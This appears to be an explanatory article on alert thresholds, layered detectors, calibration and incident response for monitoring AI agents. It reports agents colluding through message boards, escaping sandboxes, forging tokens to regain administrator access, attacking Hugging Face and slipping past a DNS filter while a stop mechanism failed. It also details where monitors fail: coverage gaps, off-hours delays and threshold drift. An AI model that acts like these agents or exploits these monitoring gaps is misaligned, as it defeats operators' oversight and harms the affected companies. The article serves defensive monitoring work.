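A pause rule like OpenAI's takes effect only after an alert, so the operator first has to set the detector's alert threshold. Harmful runs are rare, so false alerts can outnumber true ones by hundreds to one even when the detector looks accurate.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, one of them harmful. Its detector has a recall of 45% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, like the best version of Mohsin and Rahman's probe for the decision to collude. It raises about 100 false alerts a day (9,999 × 0.01) and catches a harmful run about every second day. Its precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 100), or about 0.45%.

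| False-alarm rate | Recall | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 45% | 100 | 0.45 | 0.45% |
| 0.1%, supposing the same recall | 45% | 10 | 0.45 | 4.3% |
| 0.1%, with the recall measured there | 24% | 10 | 0.24 | 2.3% |

The middle row is optimistic because a stricter threshold also misses more harmful runs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probe caught only 24% of attempts.

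Stefan Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that because computer intrusions are rare among ordinary events, a detector's false-alarm rate limits its usefulness more than its recall does.

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. If an alert takes 15 minutes to check, the first row works out to about 56 hours of work for each harmful run caught, which a company might gladly accept to prevent a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But three or four people would have to read alerts full time and stay attentive through about 220 false alerts for each true one. The people who approved agents' permission requests grew careless much sooner than that.

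Companies publish few figures on how many alerts their monitors raise. The most useful come from Anthropic's test of auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls. At the reported error rates, the quick first stage would wrongly flag about 850 of them, and about 40 (0.4%) would still be flagged after the second stage. These figures are for single calls, and a run may contain hundreds. If errors were independent, a run of 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), so a rate of 0.4% per call can't be compared directly with a rate of 1% per run.

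### Cheap checks first

OpenAI's monitoring system, like Google Cloud's detector and auto mode, uses checks that need little compute to select what the more intensive checks examine. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, the investigative agent can read the whole history and run code to check the evidence. For sensitive workloads, OpenAI adds a comparison with network logs before the system decides whether to alert a person.

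Suppose, using invented figures, that a probe uses 1 unit of computing power per run, a reviewer 100 and an investigator 2,000. If the probes check 10,000 runs and pass 1,450 to the reviewer, which passes 30 to the investigator, the total is 10,000 + 145,000 + 60,000 = 215,000 units. That is about 1% of the 20 million units the investigator would use to read every run. Real monitoring still takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

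OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes passed, to find harmful runs they missed, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Frontier training runs and internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

A random sample is a slow way to measure misses when harmful runs are rare. In the company with one harmful run a day, suppose the probes miss 20% of them, or one every five days. A 5% sample would include one of those misses about every 100 days. The company would measure the miss rate more quickly by planting test cases and counting how many the probes miss.

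### Detectors that fail on the same cases

Multiplying several detectors' miss rates to estimate how many attempts they would all miss assumes that their misses are independent. Suppose two monitors read agents' public messages and each catches 40% of collusion attempts. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of attempts, so together they would catch 64%.

In 57% of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committee tests, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. If two monitors are both unable to detect those attempts, together they can catch at most 43% of all attempts. Adding eight more monitors of the same kind wouldn't raise that limit, although multiplying the ten miss rates as if they were independent would give a recall above 99%.

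Multiplication also goes wrong for false alarms. Suppose an alert requires two detectors to agree, and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Multiplying gives 0.01%, or one false alert a day in 10,000 runs. The correct calculation is

P(both flag) = P(first flags) × P(second flags, given that the first did)

If honest teams that use private channels set off both detectors, the second might also flag 80% of the first one's false alarms. The combined false-alarm rate is then 1% × 80% = 0.8%, or 80 false alerts a day.

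The remedy is to test the whole system on the same cases. Anthropic did this with auto mode, whose two stages read the same text and differ only in their final instruction. The test showed something that testing each stage separately could not have shown. The second stage kept only about 5% of the first stage's false alarms (0.4 / 8.5), but it also let through about 11% of the dangerous actions the first stage had caught.

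Detectors that use different evidence should miss fewer of the same cases. Anthropic's classifier isn't given the agent's reasoning, so a dangerous action can trigger it even if the agent has hidden its motives. A chain-of-thought monitor can catch a plan revealed in the reasoning even when the action looks harmless.

### Calibrating on harmless runs

An operator can set a threshold without any examples of misconduct, by scoring a set of harmless runs and choosing a value that few of them exceed. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee. To get a false-alarm rate of at most α from *m* harmless runs, the operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position

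k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 runs and α = 1%, *k* is 990. The 999 scores leave 1,000 gaps that a new score could fall into, counting the two ends. If the new run is harmless and resembles the others, it is equally likely to land in any of them. Ten gaps lie above the 990th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000.

Very low false-alarm rates require many runs. For α = 0.1%, 999 runs are just enough, but the threshold is then the highest score, so a single odd run determines it. Even Mohsin and Rahman's larger set of 3,894 harmless episodes allows only four false alarms at that rate. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.26%, or 3 to 26 false alerts a day in the example company.

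The runs also have to be harmless. If the ten highest-scoring of the 999 runs were unnoticed attacks, the threshold would equal the lowest of those ten scores, and similar attacks could score below it and trigger no alert.

#### When prompts change

The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the old ones. It failed when Mohsin and Rahman reworded the agents' instructions in ways that were new to the probe. Honest agents with private instructions then scored higher than expected, so the detector raised more false alarms than the guarantee allowed.

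A small shift can cause this. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 1% false alarms. If new wording raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to about 3.4%. The example company would get about 340 false alerts a day instead of 100, even though no agent's behavior had changed.

Mohsin and Rahman address this by keeping one wording out of the probe's training and setting the threshold on harmless episodes that use it. Like future episodes, these contain wording the probe was not trained on. The actual false-alarm rate was 1.0% when the target was 1%, and 5.6% when the target was 5%.

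Moving a detector to a new task can also raise its false alarm rate. A threshold set for 1% false alarms on committee votes gave 2.5% on code review, and one set on code review gave 4.0% on committee votes. The probe still ranked episodes well, so only the threshold needed changing. Resetting it requires harmless runs from the new task but no examples of collusion. An operator who rewrites an agent's prompt should therefore recalibrate the detector before relying on its alerts.

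### What to do after an alert

AWS advises operators to write a plan for coordination alerts in advance, covering how to investigate, whom to involve and how to repair the damage. Suppose an alert in the invoice system reports that the coordinator and the payments agent have split the 9,600-dollar bill. The plan could be:

1. Copy the logs, both agents' transcripts and the contents of their sandboxes to storage that no agent can reach.
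2. Follow the parent tasks up to the clerk and down to every agent that received work, then add any agent that read the same shared files.
3. Suspend the credentials and channels that these agents share.
4. Pause their runs without deleting them, and check that they have stopped.
5. Tell the clerk, the supplier and anyone else affected.

This order preserves the evidence, provided the first two steps take about a minute. If money is still leaving the account, the operator should suspend the payments agent's credential first.

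OpenAI's response in July shows how hard these steps are to complete. On 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version of the model.

Withdrawing credentials wasn't enough either. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's cache, including encrypted signing-key material, the means to decrypt it and token-forging code. They used these to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to cancel known tokens, replace keys and remove what agents leave behind.

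A stop command can also fail. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached an outside service. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop mechanism failed and engineers had to stop the run by hand, according to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failure. Operators should test the stop mechanism as regularly as they test the detector.

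Telling affected parties can mean finding people nobody had thought of. Besides telling Hugging Face, OpenAI had to trace the owner of an account on an outside storage platform. Agents had used that account, whose password had leaked, to store stolen credentials and attack tools.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to notify responders within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. Its pause rule then gives them 30 minutes to rule out a severe alert. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI is building a system to end evaluations if nobody answers.

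The time allowed for notification starts when the monitor finds something, so the full delay can be longer than an hour. OpenAI is moving towards checking frontier training runs at least every 30 minutes. At that interval, an agent could act for up to 90 minutes before a pause: 30 until the next check, 30 until the notification and 30 for the decision.

The new rule favours pausing a run when there is doubt, rather than letting it continue, as happened on 27 June. But a pause in June might not have prevented the attack two weeks later, because the research model had already trained while agents were using the board. A pause would have helped mainly by giving staff a reason to ask why agents in separate runs were talking, and to close the channel before restarting.

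When OpenAI replayed the July activity, its new monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after agents escaped the sandbox. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this test. Because the alert came after the escape, the replay doesn't show whether the monitors would have flagged the message board alone.

According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), alerts from outside frontier training reach people only during working hours, and alerts on internal Codex traffic are switched off. The attack on Hugging Face began on a weekend, and an alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

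### Needless pauses and delay

An operator should pause a run when the expected harm from letting it continue exceeds the cost of stopping it:

p × L > C

Here *p* is the probability that the alert is true, *L* is the loss a pause would prevent and *C* is the cost of the pause. If a needless pause wastes $2,000 of work and a timely one prevents a loss of $100,000, pausing is worthwhile when *p* is above 2%. In the table of rare events, the alerts with a precision of 2.3% and 4.3% justify an automatic pause, but those at 0.45% don't. If the loss is $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.2% and all three are precise enough to justify one.

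*L* is the hardest number to estimate. On 27 June, nobody could have known that agents using a message board would break into another company. If the responders counted only the damage they could already see, continuing would have looked reasonable.

In July, agents posted working credentials on the board only 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server. A notification that took the full 30 minutes would have arrived after the credentials had spread. But the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters, so stopping them within 90 minutes could still have prevented most of the damage.

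Needless pauses waste computing time, and staff who see their work stopped for nothing may press for a higher threshold or assume that the next alert is false too. OpenAI's wider safety pauses have been even more disruptive. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

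False alarms do less harm when the response to an alert is small. Auto mode blocks the suspicious action and lets the agent look for a safer method, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, it stops the agent and calls in a person. The limit of 20 suits short sessions better than long ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session of 5,000 tool calls would reach about 20 blocked actions by chance. OpenAI has built a monitor for long tasks that reads the agent's full sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it.

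Weak alerts can also be useful when counted together. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how often monitors flag misconduct during training and using the trend to help decide whether to continue or change the run. A rise from 20 flags a day to 60 deserves attention even if no single flag justifies a pause.

### What a team should measure

Time to detection runs from the first unauthorised act to the first alert that leads someone to that act. Time to decision runs from that alert to the choice to pause or continue. A team needs to measure both, because a fast detector is little use if the alert goes unread or leads to the wrong choice.

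| Case | Time to detection | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| First message board | 46 days, from 12 May to 27 June | Responders let the run continue |
| Board on the rebuilt server | Almost 11 days, from 8 to 19 July | Responders began stopping runs after 5 hours 34 minutes |
| DNS escape, 20 September | Within 15 minutes | A person began reviewing after 3 minutes |

The September figures are far better, but an escape to the internet is also a clearer signal than a note on a package server, so teams should compare times only for similar kinds of misconduct. They should also report the slowest cases, because an average can hide one alert that went unanswered all weekend.

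The share of alerts reviewed shows whether staff can keep up. If a team reviews a random 30 of the 100 alerts it gets each day, a detector with 45% recall leads to action on only about 14% of harmful runs (0.45 × 0.3). A team can raise the share of alerts it reviews by reading less carefully, so it should mix known harmful cases into the queue and count how many the reviewers recognise.

It should also record how much of the traffic the monitor covers. According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have escaped review between May and July. Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its traffic, including the traffic that contained the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. At that rate, a harmful run has about a one in 500 chance of being reviewed.

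Time to detection covers only the cases that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out missed ones. Drills can fill part of this gap. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has its strongest models try to escape their environments and contact agents they should be isolated from. The team running such a drill knows exactly when the first message was sent, so it can time the alert and count the drills that produced no alert.
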